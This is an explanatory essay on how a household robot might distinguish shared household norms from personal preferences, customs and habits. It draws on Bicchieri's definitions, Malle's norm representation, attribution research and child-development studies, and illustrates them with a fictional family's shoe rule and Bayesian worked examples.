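# How a Household Robot Can Tell Shared Norms from Personal Preferences and Habits

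## What is the difference between a household norm, a personal preference and a habit?

A household norm is a rule that the members of a household largely follow and expect one another to follow. A personal preference is what one person would choose for themselves, without demanding it of others. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers after enough repetition, and it may continue even when the person no longer wants its result. All three produce regular behaviour, which a robot that lives with a family will notice within days, but it may still have no evidence about which of them caused it. The robot needs to distinguish them because it may have to tell a visitor about a norm, while a preference concerns only the person who has it and a habit usually requires no response.

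Designers can avoid the problem by writing the rules down. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an AI model controls a robot in simulated homes, gives the robot the household's rules for the week. It sorts what the robot must remember about each resident into events and routines, preferences, constraints such as allergies, and ownership of objects. A routine requires at least two observations, and a robot that infers a habit from only one fails the episode. However, few real families keep a written list of rules, and even many observations can establish that a behavior is regular without establishing why.

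In a fictional household, Ana, Ben and their teenage daughter Caro take their shoes off at the front door, and the robot has watched them do so every day for a month. Then a guest, Dev, walks in with his shoes on. Ana may have made a rule when the new carpet arrived, or each of them may simply find socks more comfortable. Caro may do it only because her parents do, and Ben may have kept a habit from an earlier flat. The robot's observations fit all of these explanations, so it cannot tell from them whether Dev has broken a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the general point that a purely behavioural definition of norms cannot distinguish shared rules of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning.

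Surveys suggest that a robot could mistake residents' own practice of removing their shoes for a rule that applies to guests. CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* (2023) reports a poll of 1,181 US adults. Nearly two in three said they take their shoes off at home, but two thirds of those people do not ask guests to do the same. A robot that saw the residents without shoes and corrected every visitor would usually be stricter than the residents. The robot also can't tell from guests' behavior alone whether the household has a norm. When YouGov polled 1,000 US adults, 55% said that as guests they do whatever the host prefers, while 59% said that as hosts they want guests to do whatever is most comfortable. Dev may therefore be waiting for his hosts to show a preference while they are leaving the choice to him.

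### Bicchieri's definitions

*Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *Norms in the Wild* (2016), sorts shared patterns of behaviour by people's reasons for following them. Bicchieri wrote for people who want to change harmful practices such as child marriage but keep failing because they misjudge why those practices persist. Her tools work just as well for behaviour in a household.

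She begins with preferences, by which she means what someone is disposed to choose all things considered, not what they like. In this sense, someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A conditional preference is a preference for doing something only if others do it or think it ought to be done. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a flatmate who will keep the common bathroom clean if the others do. An unconditional preference doesn't depend on what others do or think ought to be done.

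Conditional preferences depend on two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do. For example, Caro expects her parents to take off their shoes when they come in. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. Caro believes her parents think she ought to take off her shoes, and she may have this expectation even if she finds the rule silly. Bicchieri also excludes an "ought" that is merely prudential. Friends may tell a person to diet for the sake of their health, but they will not punish them for eating a slice of cake. If Ana says "take those off, your feet are soaked", the robot should not record a rule, because she is giving advice.

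Bicchieri defines three patterns. A custom is a pattern that people unconditionally prefer to follow because it meets their needs. For example, people open umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. If Ana, Ben and Caro each go shoeless because they like warm socks on a wooden floor, and each would do so alone, their shoelessness is a custom. A descriptive norm is a pattern that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their reference network follow it. The reference network is the people who matter to that particular choice. Fashions and driving on the left are descriptive norms. Many psychologists use "descriptive norm" for anything commonly done, including customs, but Bicchieri finds that too vague to be useful. If Caro went barefoot because her parents did, would stop when they stopped, and nobody cared either way, she would be following a descriptive norm.

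A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most of those people believe they ought to follow it. Here, a household norm is a social norm whose reference network is the household. Others may respond with sanctions, which penalise breaches or reward compliance. Bicchieri describes penalties ranging from slight displeasure to extreme punishment, and those in a household will mostly be mild.

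Bicchieri therefore classifies a behaviour by what people would do if others acted or believed differently. Would they carry on regardless of the others? If not, is seeing the others do it enough, or must they also believe that the others think they should? A correlation between expectations and behaviour does not answer these questions. Everyone in Philadelphia wears a warm coat in winter and expects everyone else to, but that expectation is not why they wear one. When Bicchieri taught at Carnegie Mellon University, many computer students walked through the snow in shorts and flip-flops, and everyone else on campus still wore coats. The household equivalent would be a week in which Ben kept his shoes on indoors. Such weeks are rare, so a robot may have to ask people what they would do.

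### Demand, generality and force

Bicchieri's definitions lie in people's heads. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, wanted something a machine could store. For them a norm is an instruction, within a community, to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members demand this of one another to some degree and enough of them actually do it. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list of entries:

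N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is a deontic operator, which marks the action as required, permitted or forbidden, and its subscript f is how strongly people demand it. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community complies. One proposal that Malle and colleagues report puts D on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. A robot that is unsure can store an interval for force and prevalence instead of a single number. For the shoe rule, S might be the three residents, C coming in through the front door, A taking off one's shoes, D_f between 0.3 and 0.8, and P 0.95.

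The interval on force is wide and the figure for prevalence is narrow because a month of watching shows how often people do something more clearly than whether they demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues make the same distinction with coffee. Putting milk in it is a widespread preference, because many people do it but do not demand that others do. In the tuple, milk has high prevalence and no force. Getting in line at the coffee shop is a norm, because people both do it and demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues add that a robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the machine learns to collect reward, would not distinguish norms from preferences unless its designers built that in. Forgetting Ana's milk and walking on the carpet would both annoy her and lower the robot's reward.

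The context entry matters too. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant and asked some of them what one is supposed to do there. They took the ten prescriptions named most often for each of eight scenes, and 70 of these 80 belonged to only one scene. None of the scenes was a particular family's hallway, but the finding is a reason for a robot not to assume, without further evidence, that the shoe rule also applies on the balcony or in the garage.

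Psychologists who study children use two similar criteria, generality and force. Generality is how far a rule or pattern extends across people, and force is how strongly people demand that a rule be followed. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, treat binding force and generality as perhaps the most crucial features distinguishing norms from merely idiosyncratic acts. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, show how easily a demand at home can have force without generality. A child whose mother wants a clean room may wonder whether cleanliness is a general expectation or whether Mom just likes it clean. The demand has force in both cases, because the child has to obey, but it is general only in the first.

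*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. The convention must have generic scope, which means that it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A family's own way of celebrating birthdays is a convention of narrow scope. By that standard, Ana's shoe rule is not a norm, however sharply she enforces it.

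The disagreement is mostly about a word. Leibo and colleagues say they want an impersonal concept and that other theories may suit families better. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier statement of the theory, allows that small-scope patterns of sanctioning also help determine what is appropriate within their own scope, which is all a household robot needs. Their point about scope still matters in practice, since a rule that three people share gives no information about the house next door and may not apply to Dev. Jensen and colleagues note that conventional norms, unlike moral ones, typically apply only to people who have explicitly or implicitly agreed to them. It is doubtful that Dev agreed to the rule by ringing the bell. A polite request would probably settle the matter, because nearly all the Americans in the CBS News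 poll would consider it reasonable for a host to ask them to take off their shoes.

The definitions also differ on rules that nobody likes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro each find the shoe rule tiresome but think the other two care about it. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance, and it is one possible explanation for a figure she cites from a UNICEF study: in the median country, about half of caregivers who disapprove of physical punishment use it anyway. On her definition the shoe rule is still a social norm, because it rests on what each person believes about the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group actually have the supporting attitude and a significant proportion know this. On their definition the household has no shoe norm, and the residents are mistaken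 about one another's attitudes. Bicchieri's definition is more useful to the robot for predicting what will happen when Dev walks in, because all three residents will behave as if the rule were in force.

### Where habit fits

In everyday speech, a habit is anything a person does often. Scientific definitions also include a cause, as *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* points out. The usual cause is an association in memory between a situation and a response. Once repetition has made this association strong enough, the situation can trigger the action by itself, according to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* gives the example of drivers who switch from a manual to an automatic car and find that their old responses persist. Similarly, Ben might bend down to untie his laces when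 he has only come home to get his keys.

Unlike a norm or a preference, a habit is therefore defined by what triggers the action, whether or not anyone demands the result. The categories can overlap, and norms usually do overlap with habits. Leibo and colleagues list as a basic fact about norms that people follow them mainly through automatic and habitual processes. For example, people who have lived with a strict shoe rule for ten years follow it without thinking about it.

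The table gives the pure cases, with Dev as the newcomer.

| | Whom does it bind? | What happens if the others stop? | What happens if someone breaks the pattern? | What should the robot do for Dev? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household norm | All members; guests only if the members include them | Most people eventually stop too | Someone may object, if only with a look | Find out whether the rule covers guests and, if it does, mention it early and quietly |
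| Descriptive norm | Nobody, though people follow each other's lead | People change with them | Surprise at most | Describe what people here usually do, if he seems unsure |
| Custom | Nobody | Each person carries on | Nothing, apart from any discomfort to the person concerned | Offer the same convenience, such as slippers |
| Personal preference | Nobody; it guides only the person who has it | That person carries on | Nobody else minds | Ask what he would like |
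| Habit | Nobody | The person carries on | The person may not notice | Nothing |

Custom, preference and habit have similar entries in the middle columns. Dev will hardly notice if the robot confuses them with one another, but he will notice if it mistakes any of them for a norm.

### Mixed cases

Caro has told everyone to leave her desk alone. How she wants it arranged is a personal preference, but she is also demanding that Ana, Ben and the robot not touch it. If they accept that Caro decides about her own desk, the household has a norm whose details she sets. In Malle's notation, the action is moving things on Caro's desk and the operator is a strong prohibition. The norm stays the same even if Caro decides tomorrow that she wants her books on the left instead of the right. If Ana and Ben ignored her demand and saw nothing wrong in doing so, Caro would still have her preference, but there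 would be no household norm. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people can teach a household robot about their things, draws a similar distinction between ownership, with the norms that come with it, and preferences about where objects go.

People can also enjoy what a norm requires. Ben says he likes the feel of the carpet, so the robot could conclude that he takes off his shoes for pleasure and that no rule is involved. Bicchieri warns against this inference because people tend to value what a well-established norm stands for, and an outsider can then mistake their approval for the full explanation of their behaviour. Some health campaigns made this mistake. They taught mothers the benefits of breastfeeding immediately after birth, expecting behaviour to follow belief, but failed to change the practice because they had overlooked what women expected others, such as their mothers-in-law, to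 do and think. Ben's enjoyment is evidence that he has his own reason to take off his shoes, but the robot would still need to find out whether he would feel obliged to do so on a day when his feet were cold.

People can also follow the same pattern for different reasons. Bicchieri notes that the same practice may be a custom in one population and a social norm in another, and that a rule of fairness may be a social norm for some individuals and an unconditional moral conviction for others. This can happen even among three people. Ana would go shoeless in an empty house, while Caro does it because her mother expects it.

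Bicchieri grants that a custom may turn into a norm over time and back again, but she treats the two as separate when diagnosing a practice. A reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that one practice can be both at once, using an example from the philosophers Henderson and Graham. Many people wash their hands to protect their own health, which makes handwashing a custom. But some people, at least on some days, are already ill or resistant and gain little from it. They may wash because they see it as a contribution to everyone's health, and partly on condition that others do it and expect it. One should then ask how much of the practice each explanation accounts for.

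The objection is sound, and it applies to any robot that keeps one label per practice. Suppose each resident comes home ten times and takes off their shoes every time, thirty removals in all. If the other two stopped and no longer minded, Ana would still do it ten times, Ben six times and Caro once. Seventeen of the thirty removals therefore come from unconditional preferences, and thirteen depend on the others. A robot that went by the majority would record "custom" and say nothing to Dev. But Ana, who would take off her shoes regardless, may also insist that everyone else do so. Whether Dev is about to upset his hosts depends on how strongly they demand the practice, not on how much of their own behaviour the norm explains. It would be better for the robot to store whether each resident would do it anyway, how strongly they demand it and of whom, and to choose a label only when an action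 depends on it. To advise a guest, for example, the robot needs to know whether anyone would object if a guest kept their shoes on, but to put out slippers in the morning it needs to know who likes slippers.

Such entries will always be uncertain, but the robot can use probability theory to consider several explanations at once and adjust its confidence in each. An explanation's prior probability is its probability before the robot takes a given piece of evidence into account, and its posterior probability is its probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/3 that the household has a norm covering guests and 2/3 that it has only a custom, which makes the odds 1 to 2. Ben then frowns at Dev's shoes. If a frown has a probability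 of 0.6 under the norm and 0.1 under the custom, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 2, or 3 to 1, so the posterior probability of the norm is 3/4. The previous month of bare feet may have been equally probable under both explanations. If so, its likelihood ratio is 1, and another year of bare feet would not change the odds.

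## How much can a robot learn from who does it and how often?

The robot's month of observations contains some evidence about the shoe rule, but the number of people who took off their shoes matters much more than the number of times they did it. If Ana takes hers off thirty days in a row, the robot can predict with near certainty that she will do so tomorrow, but it has learned little about Ben and nothing about what anyone would demand of Dev. Once Ben and Caro take theirs off too, even once each, a shared cause becomes more likely, which may be a rule or just a muddy garden path.

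### Kelley's three comparisons

The social psychologist Harold Kelley described this kind of reasoning in 1967. He proposed that people explain what someone does by making three comparisons. Consensus is whether other people respond the same way to the same thing. Distinctiveness is whether the person responds this way only to that thing. Consistency is whether the person responds to it this way every time.

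McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's theory by giving Yale undergraduates 16 short reports, such as that John laughs at a comedian. For each report, 64 of the students also learned whether almost everyone or hardly anyone laughs at this comedian (consensus), whether John laughs at other comedians (distinctiveness), and whether he has laughed at this one before (consistency). They then chose whether the cause was something about John, something about the comedian, the circumstances, or a combination. McArthur expected them to credit the comedian when consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were all high. She expected them to credit John when he had always laughed at this comedian but also laughed at most others, and hardly anyone else laughed at this one. All three kinds of information significantly affected the students' choices.

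At the front door, consistency is high because Ana takes off her shoes every day, and consensus is high because Ben and Caro do too. Distinctiveness is harder to judge because the robot never leaves home and can't see what Ana does at her sister's house or at work. It can only compare the front door with the other doors it can see, such as the one to the balcony. If she keeps her shoes on there, then under Kelley's scheme, the cause of her behaviour is something about the front door.

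However, "something about the front door" could be a rule, a pale carpet or a convenient shoe rack. The three comparisons can separate Ana's own taste from a cause the residents share, but not a norm from a custom, because they cover what people do and not what they demand of one another. *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (Malle, 2003) criticises Kelley's model as a theory of how people explain behaviour and proposes another. That criticism matters less here, since a robot can use the comparisons as evidence whether or not people reason that way.

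### Many days, few people

A hierarchical model shows exactly how watching the same people for more days differs from watching more people. At the lower level, each resident has their own probability of taking off their shoes when they come in. At the upper level, these probabilities vary around an average, μ, which describes what people in this home tend to do, including someone the robot hasn't met yet. Watching Ana gives the robot direct information about her probability, but it changes what the robot expects of Ben only by changing the robot's estimate of μ.

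Suppose the robot watches n people k times each and uses the overall share of shoe removals as its estimate of μ. The variance of that estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be off, is

Var = (τ² + σ²/k) / n

Here τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the average variance within one person across arrivals. More repetitions shrink only the second term, while more people shrink both. With the invented values μ = 0.5, τ² = 0.09 and σ² = 0.16, watching Ana once gives a variance of 0.25. Watching her thirty times reduces it to about 0.095, and it would never fall below 0.09 however often the robot watched her. Watching Ana, Ben and Caro once each gives 0.083, so the robot learns more about the home from those three arrivals than from any number of arrivals by Ana.

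The robot doesn't know τ² in advance either, and it can learn how much people differ only by comparing them. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) shows how a learner might begin by assuming that people don't differ at all. It compares a simple model, in which everyone has the same preferences, with a more flexible one, in which each person's preferences are a separate draw from a common distribution. The flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so it spreads its probability over many patterns that never occur. The simple model is therefore more probable when there are few observations, and the flexible one becomes more probable only as small but reliable differences between people accumulate.

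In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked the child for some food. Only 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds were broccoli, against 69% of those from 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children were reasoning sensibly but had seen too few clashes of taste to give up the idea that everyone likes crackers. A robot in its first week with a family would be in the same position, and might reasonably, but wrongly, set out Ana's favourite tea for everyone.

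### Three residents at the door

The strength of the evidence from consensus depends on the alternative to a norm. Suppose that each resident takes off their shoes with probability 0.9 if the household has a norm. If they merely have independent tastes, the probability is 0.4 each. If a muddy path and a handy shoe rack encourage a custom, it is 0.8. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. Given any one explanation, the residents' choices count as independent, so the probability that all three comply is the product of three equal numbers:

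- norm: 0.9³ = 0.729
- independent tastes: 0.4³ = 0.064
- custom: 0.8³ = 0.512

Dividing the first number by each of the others gives the likelihood ratios. Consensus is about 11 times as likely under a norm as under independent tastes, but only 1.4 times as likely as under a custom. If the robot started by considering all three explanations equally likely, it would now assign a probability of 56% to the norm, 39% to the custom and 5% to independent tastes.

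A larger family would help only a little. Each extra resident who complies multiplies the ratio of norm to custom by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Two residents give 1.3 to 1 and four give 1.6 to 1, and the robot would need twenty to reach 10 to 1. One exception also matters a great deal in a small group. If Ana and Ben take off their shoes but Caro keeps hers on, the probabilities become 0.081 for the norm, 0.096 for independent tastes and 0.128 for the custom. The norm drops from the most probable explanation to the least, even though Caro, a teenager, may just be ignoring her parents' rule.

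More days of observation do little to make up for the shortage of people. The figures 0.9 and 0.8 describe how likely a resident is to be someone who takes off their shoes. After Ana has done so for a week, her next removal is nearly certain under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Three residents make ninety arrivals in thirty days, and a robot that counted each one as new evidence would raise 1.125 to the 90th power, get about 40,000, and wrongly become almost certain of the norm. If 0.9 were the chance of removal on each arrival, ninety removals out of ninety would have a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 even under the norm. The long product also magnifies any error in the guesses. If the figure for the mud and the rack were 0.9, the same as for a rule, the true ratio would be 1 however long the robot watched.

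The ratio of 11 to 1 against independent tastes is probably too high as well, because tastes within a family are seldom independent. Ana and Ben chose the carpet together, and Caro grew up with it. If there is an even chance that all three have the same taste, and their tastes are otherwise independent, the probability that they all comply without a norm is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.064, or 0.232. The ratio then falls to about 3 to 1.

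The robot would learn more from a change in the surroundings than from more days of the same. If the path dries out in August and the rack goes to the cellar while Ben paints the hall, a custom that depended on the wet path and the rack should weaken. If people still take their shoes off, that would be evidence against such a custom, although habit could also keep the pattern going for a while.

### What children infer from one person and from two

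What people choose also depends on what is available, and even young children take this into account. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box of toys. Three- and four-year-olds then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked, in two rounds. On average, they picked the red disc 1.67 times out of two when only 18% of the toys in the box were red discs, 1.29 times when half were, and 0.96 times when all were. A choice is poor evidence of a preference when there were no alternatives, so if Ben uses the blue mug while all the others are in the dishwasher, the robot shouldn't conclude that he likes it. It would have to record what else he could have chosen.

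In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues used the same three proportions but varied the number of people. Preschoolers saw either one or two demonstrators select objects that made up 18%, 50% or 100% of those available. Children took one demonstrator's choices to show only that demonstrator's preference. When two demonstrators made the same selection, children expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They expected agents of a different kind to share it only when both demonstrators had picked the rare objects. The single demonstrator made the same selection twice, so children seem to have generalized because a second person made it, and not merely because they saw it again.

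The hierarchical model would predict this pattern. But although the children inferred that others would like the object too, this doesn't mean they thought others ought to choose it. The same caution applies to imitation. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which children gave up their own way of operating a device more readily for a method that several people used than for one person's method. They point out, however, that children may copy a majority for reasons other than wanting to follow a convention.

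Infants who repeatedly see one person choose an object can learn that person's preference and apply it to similar objects, without expecting other people to share it. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, showed thirty 13-month-olds in Shanghai a video of an actor who picked one of two differently shaped objects and said "I like this". The video repeated until the infants lost interest, after about nine showings on average. The objects then changed colour and swapped places. Infants looked longer, which researchers read as surprise, when the same actor now preferred the other shape, but they formed no expectation about which shape a new actor would prefer. When each actor asked which object he or she liked, an eye tracker showed that the infants picked out the right shape only for the familiar actor. A second experiment without these questions found the same pattern in looking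 times.

### A norm from a single action

In contrast to these results, *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which one action by one person was enough for children to infer a norm. An adult pulled objects out of her bag, laughed at them and did something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with a piece of wood. Some three-year-olds watched her do this for their benefit ("Look!"). Others saw a stranger do it on purpose at a nearby table, and a third group saw the stranger do it by accident ("Oops!"). A puppet that had been asleep then got the same result in a different way, and the researchers counted on how many of four trials each child objected or corrected it.

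| Average number of trials with a protest, out of four | Shown to the child | Deliberate, seen by chance | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Experiment 2: junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Each experiment tested 48 children. In both, the children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents, and whether the adult had addressed them made no significant difference. In the second experiment the adult took scraps of bark and crumpled paper out of a rubbish bag, so neither the objects nor the situation suggested a right way to do anything. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists".

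One action was enough here, though one person's choice was not in the other studies, partly because the behaviour was different. The demonstrators in the preference studies chose things, and liking a thing explains why someone chooses it. The adult with the rubbish bag showed a way of doing something, with no visible purpose. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that children can't be treating every deliberate action as a norm, and suggest that they do this when an action is arbitrary and seems to be done for its own sake.

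*Is It Personal or Is It Social?* (Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for this explanation because it compares different kinds of behaviour within one design. The study tested 420 preschoolers in the United States and China, with an average age of four. Each child watched someone perform a random or non-random sequence of actions, then predicted what a new person would do. The experimenters presented the actions as personal preferences, names for things, uses of objects, or rules of a game. Children extended names to the new person most readily and preferences least, with object uses and game rules in between. The effects of culture and of the non-random pattern varied with the kind of behaviour.

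The studies also measured different things. Diesendruck and colleagues and Flanagan and colleagues looked at what children expected of someone else, while Schmidt and colleagues recorded objections. Their protest count included "You should not do it this way!" but also showing the puppet the adult's action and saying "Like this!", which might just be helpfulness. Protests were also infrequent. In the second experiment, children who had seen a deliberate action by chance protested on about one trial in five. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to protest, and note that other studies with similar methods found comparable rates.

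The kind of behaviour should therefore influence how far the robot generalises from one person. Which mug Caro uses is probably her own affair, while the way Ana sorts the rubbish may well be how the household does it. Taking off shoes falls somewhere in between. Even so, one observation should give the robot no more than a hypothesis. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that a tentative belief in a norm does a child little harm if the child drops it as soon as clear evidence goes against it. A strong belief formed on minimal evidence is riskier, because the child may go on demanding something that nobody else expects.

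### From what is usual to what is required

Seeing more people do the same thing can also mislead a learner. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports a study by Roberts, Gelman and Ho with children aged 4 to 13 and adults. Participants learned what two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, typically did, such as which toys they played with. They then judged a Hibble who played with the Glerks' typical toys. Nothing in the set-up made this harmful or forbidden, but children thought the Hibble ought to behave like other Hibbles and that it was bad not to. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not judge as the children did. Children were also less inclined to disapprove when the behavior they had learned about was typical of individuals rather than a group.

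Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews evidence that in other settings adults, like children, confuse what is common with what is allowed or required. In one survey of 30 European countries, the more frequent people thought a questionable practice was, such as paying cash to avoid tax, the easier they tended to find it to justify. Tworek and Cimpian, in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, attribute part of this tendency to the way people explain regularities. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may answer that roses are beautiful, leaving out any outside cause, and can then easily conclude that roses are the right thing to give. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, were consistent with this account.

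A robot could make the same mistake by concluding that the family goes barefoot because clean floors are good, when the rack by the door would be enough to explain it. One safeguard is to keep the custom as a possible explanation with its own probability. The children's behaviour also matters because children live in households too. If Caro had a six-year-old brother, he might scold Dev for breaking a "rule" that Ana and Ben regard as a convenience.

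### Rules that bind only some members

Relying on consensus can also make the robot miss a real norm, because a norm need not apply to everyone. Caro has to be in bed by ten on school nights, but her parents stay up. A robot that looked only for agreement among all the residents would see one person out of three going to bed at ten and record a personal preference. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that such rules are ordinary: only cashiers may take money from the register, and only construction workers may operate jackhammers. The robot should therefore look for agreement within roles, such as parent, child and guest, as well as across the whole household. Caro is the only child in this home, so a rule for children and a quirk of hers will look the same to the robot until it can observe a second child, such as a sibling or a friend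 staying overnight.

Partington and colleagues studied how people work out who a rule applies to when they see only violations of it. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly a hundred inhabitants from two groups. The same proportion of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. When the rule-breakers' group made up 20% of the island, participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group in 28% of their answers. This rose to 39% when the rule-breakers' group made up 50% of the island, and to 48% when it made up 80%.

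This reasoning is called the size principle. Each new example adds the most support to the narrowest explanation that fits all the examples. If the rule covered the whole island and the examples were random, the chance that all four would come from a 20% minority would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. For an 80% majority, it would be about 41%. People followed the principle only loosely. Even with the 20% minority, 54% of the adults' usable responses confined the rule to that group. Among 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds used the proportions, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule widely whatever the proportions were. Both adults and children inferred broad rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model would.

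The same reasoning applies to the bedtime rule. Suppose the robot hears four remarks that somebody should be in bed, and all four concern Caro. If the rule covered all three residents and each was equally likely to be the one up late, the probability of this would be (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. If the rule covers only Caro, the probability is 1. Ana and Ben are up late more often than she is, which makes it even more likely that the rule covers only Caro. The robot can't do this calculation from bedtimes alone, because it needs examples that someone has identified as breaches.

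### Guests and newcomers

Guests have a role too, and agreement among the residents doesn't settle which rules apply to them. According to research that Soley (2019) reviews, children enforce norms selectively on members of their own group. Three- to six-year-olds treat the rules of a game as specific to a group but a rule against stealing as binding on everyone. A shoe rule is closer to the rules of a game. In the island experiment, Partington and colleagues also asked about a visitor from neither group who wore a ribbon. When the examples came from the 20% minority, 42% of the answers applied the rule to the visitor, compared with 28% for the other group of islanders. One possible reason is that members of the other group had been wearing ribbons all along without appearing among the examples, whereas nobody had yet had a chance to object to the visitor. Nobody has had a chance to object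 to Dev when he arrives either, so the robot should be less certain about whether a rule applies to him than about whether it applies to any resident.

Dev's behaviour is still useful evidence, because he walks up the same muddy path and past the same shoe rack but doesn't know the family's rules. If the custom explains the residents' behaviour, the mud and the rack are enough to make people take off their shoes, and Dev would keep his on with probability 0.2. If the residents are following a norm he hasn't heard of, only his own taste matters, and he would keep them on with probability 0.6. He kept them on, which favours the norm over the custom by 3 to 1. Combined with the 1.4 to 1 from the residents, this gives about 4.3 to 1. It doesn't help distinguish the norm from independent tastes, since he would keep his shoes on with probability 0.6 in either case.

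A guest who ignores a rule makes the rule more probable only because he is unlikely to know it, and because his keeping his shoes on shows that the hallway alone doesn't make people take them off. A lodger who still kept her shoes on after living there for six months would be evidence against a norm that covers her. The 3 to 1 figure is also fragile. Dev may have come for two minutes to return a drill, or have a hole in his sock, and either would make him keep his shoes on however muddy the path was.

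Dev's later visits are harder to interpret because by then he has seen what the family does. If he takes his shoes off without a word next time, Ana may have asked him to, or he may have noticed that his hosts were in socks and copied them.

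## What do reprimands, apologies and silence after a breach show?

A reprimand is evidence of force because it shows that one person demands something of another, which the robot can't learn by counting shoes on the rack. A norm and a custom look alike as long as everyone complies, but people have a reason to object to a breach only if there is a norm. The robot could therefore learn more from Dev's walk across the carpet than from the whole month before it, provided it watches how his hosts react as well as what he does.

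It also matters who reacts. Jensen and colleagues point out that people may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, whereas someone who enforces it when the breach doesn't affect them shows that they care how the group does things.

### Who complains, and who agrees

Suppose Ana has just cleaned the carpet and complains about Dev's shoes. She might be complaining because the household has a rule or because she alone dislikes mud. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri uses two ways of buying a place in a cinema queue to distinguish disliking something from feeling entitled to complain about it. In one, a newcomer pays to cut in at the front, so everyone behind waits for one more person. In the other, the last person in the queue pays the first to swap places, and nobody else loses anything. The first deal outraged her students. Many people also dislike the second, but they usually feel they have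 no right to object. A robot can observe whether other people back a complaint, as Bicchieri would expect them to in the first case, but not whether the person complaining feels entitled to do so.

Most of the complaints a robot hears will probably come from people the breach affects, like Ana. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 257 people's reports of 1,507 violations and found that people were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victims. An objection from Caro, who never cleans the carpet, would be rarer and more informative.

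The table gives invented likelihood ratios for five reactions. The first column of ratios compares a household norm with a preference of Ana's, and the second compares a household norm with a custom that nobody enforces.

| Reaction to shoes on the carpet | Norm against "only Ana minds" | Norm against "nobody minds" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has just cleaned, complains | 1.2 | 12 |
| Caro wipes away her own footprints before anyone comes | 1.5 | 30 |
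| Ben apologizes for his own shoes before anyone speaks | 2 | 8 |
| Ben backs Ana's complaint about Dev | 2.5 | 5 |
| Caro, whom the mud doesn't affect, objects to Dev's shoes | 10 | 20 |

Ana's complaint makes it unlikely that this is only a custom, but it does little to show whether it is a norm or her own preference. It is good evidence of force but poor evidence of generality, in the terms used for children's judgments. Ben's support is some evidence of generality, although he may only be keeping the peace. If he instead says "Leave him alone, he's a guest", he is objecting to the reprimand, which suggests that if there is a norm, it doesn't cover guests.

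Caro's objection best distinguishes a norm from Ana's own preference, but it would deserve a much lower ratio if Caro were four. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello showed 64 three-year-olds an adult doing something odd, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction head. Nobody called it a rule, and a puppet then moved the block in another way. Children protested in 2.47 of four tasks on average if the adult had handled the objects as though he knew them well, compared with 1.13 if he had seemed to invent the action on the spot. A small child who has watched Ana's confident routine at the door may likewise have inferred a rule from it. The child's protest would then rest on the same observations the robot already has, so the robot shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

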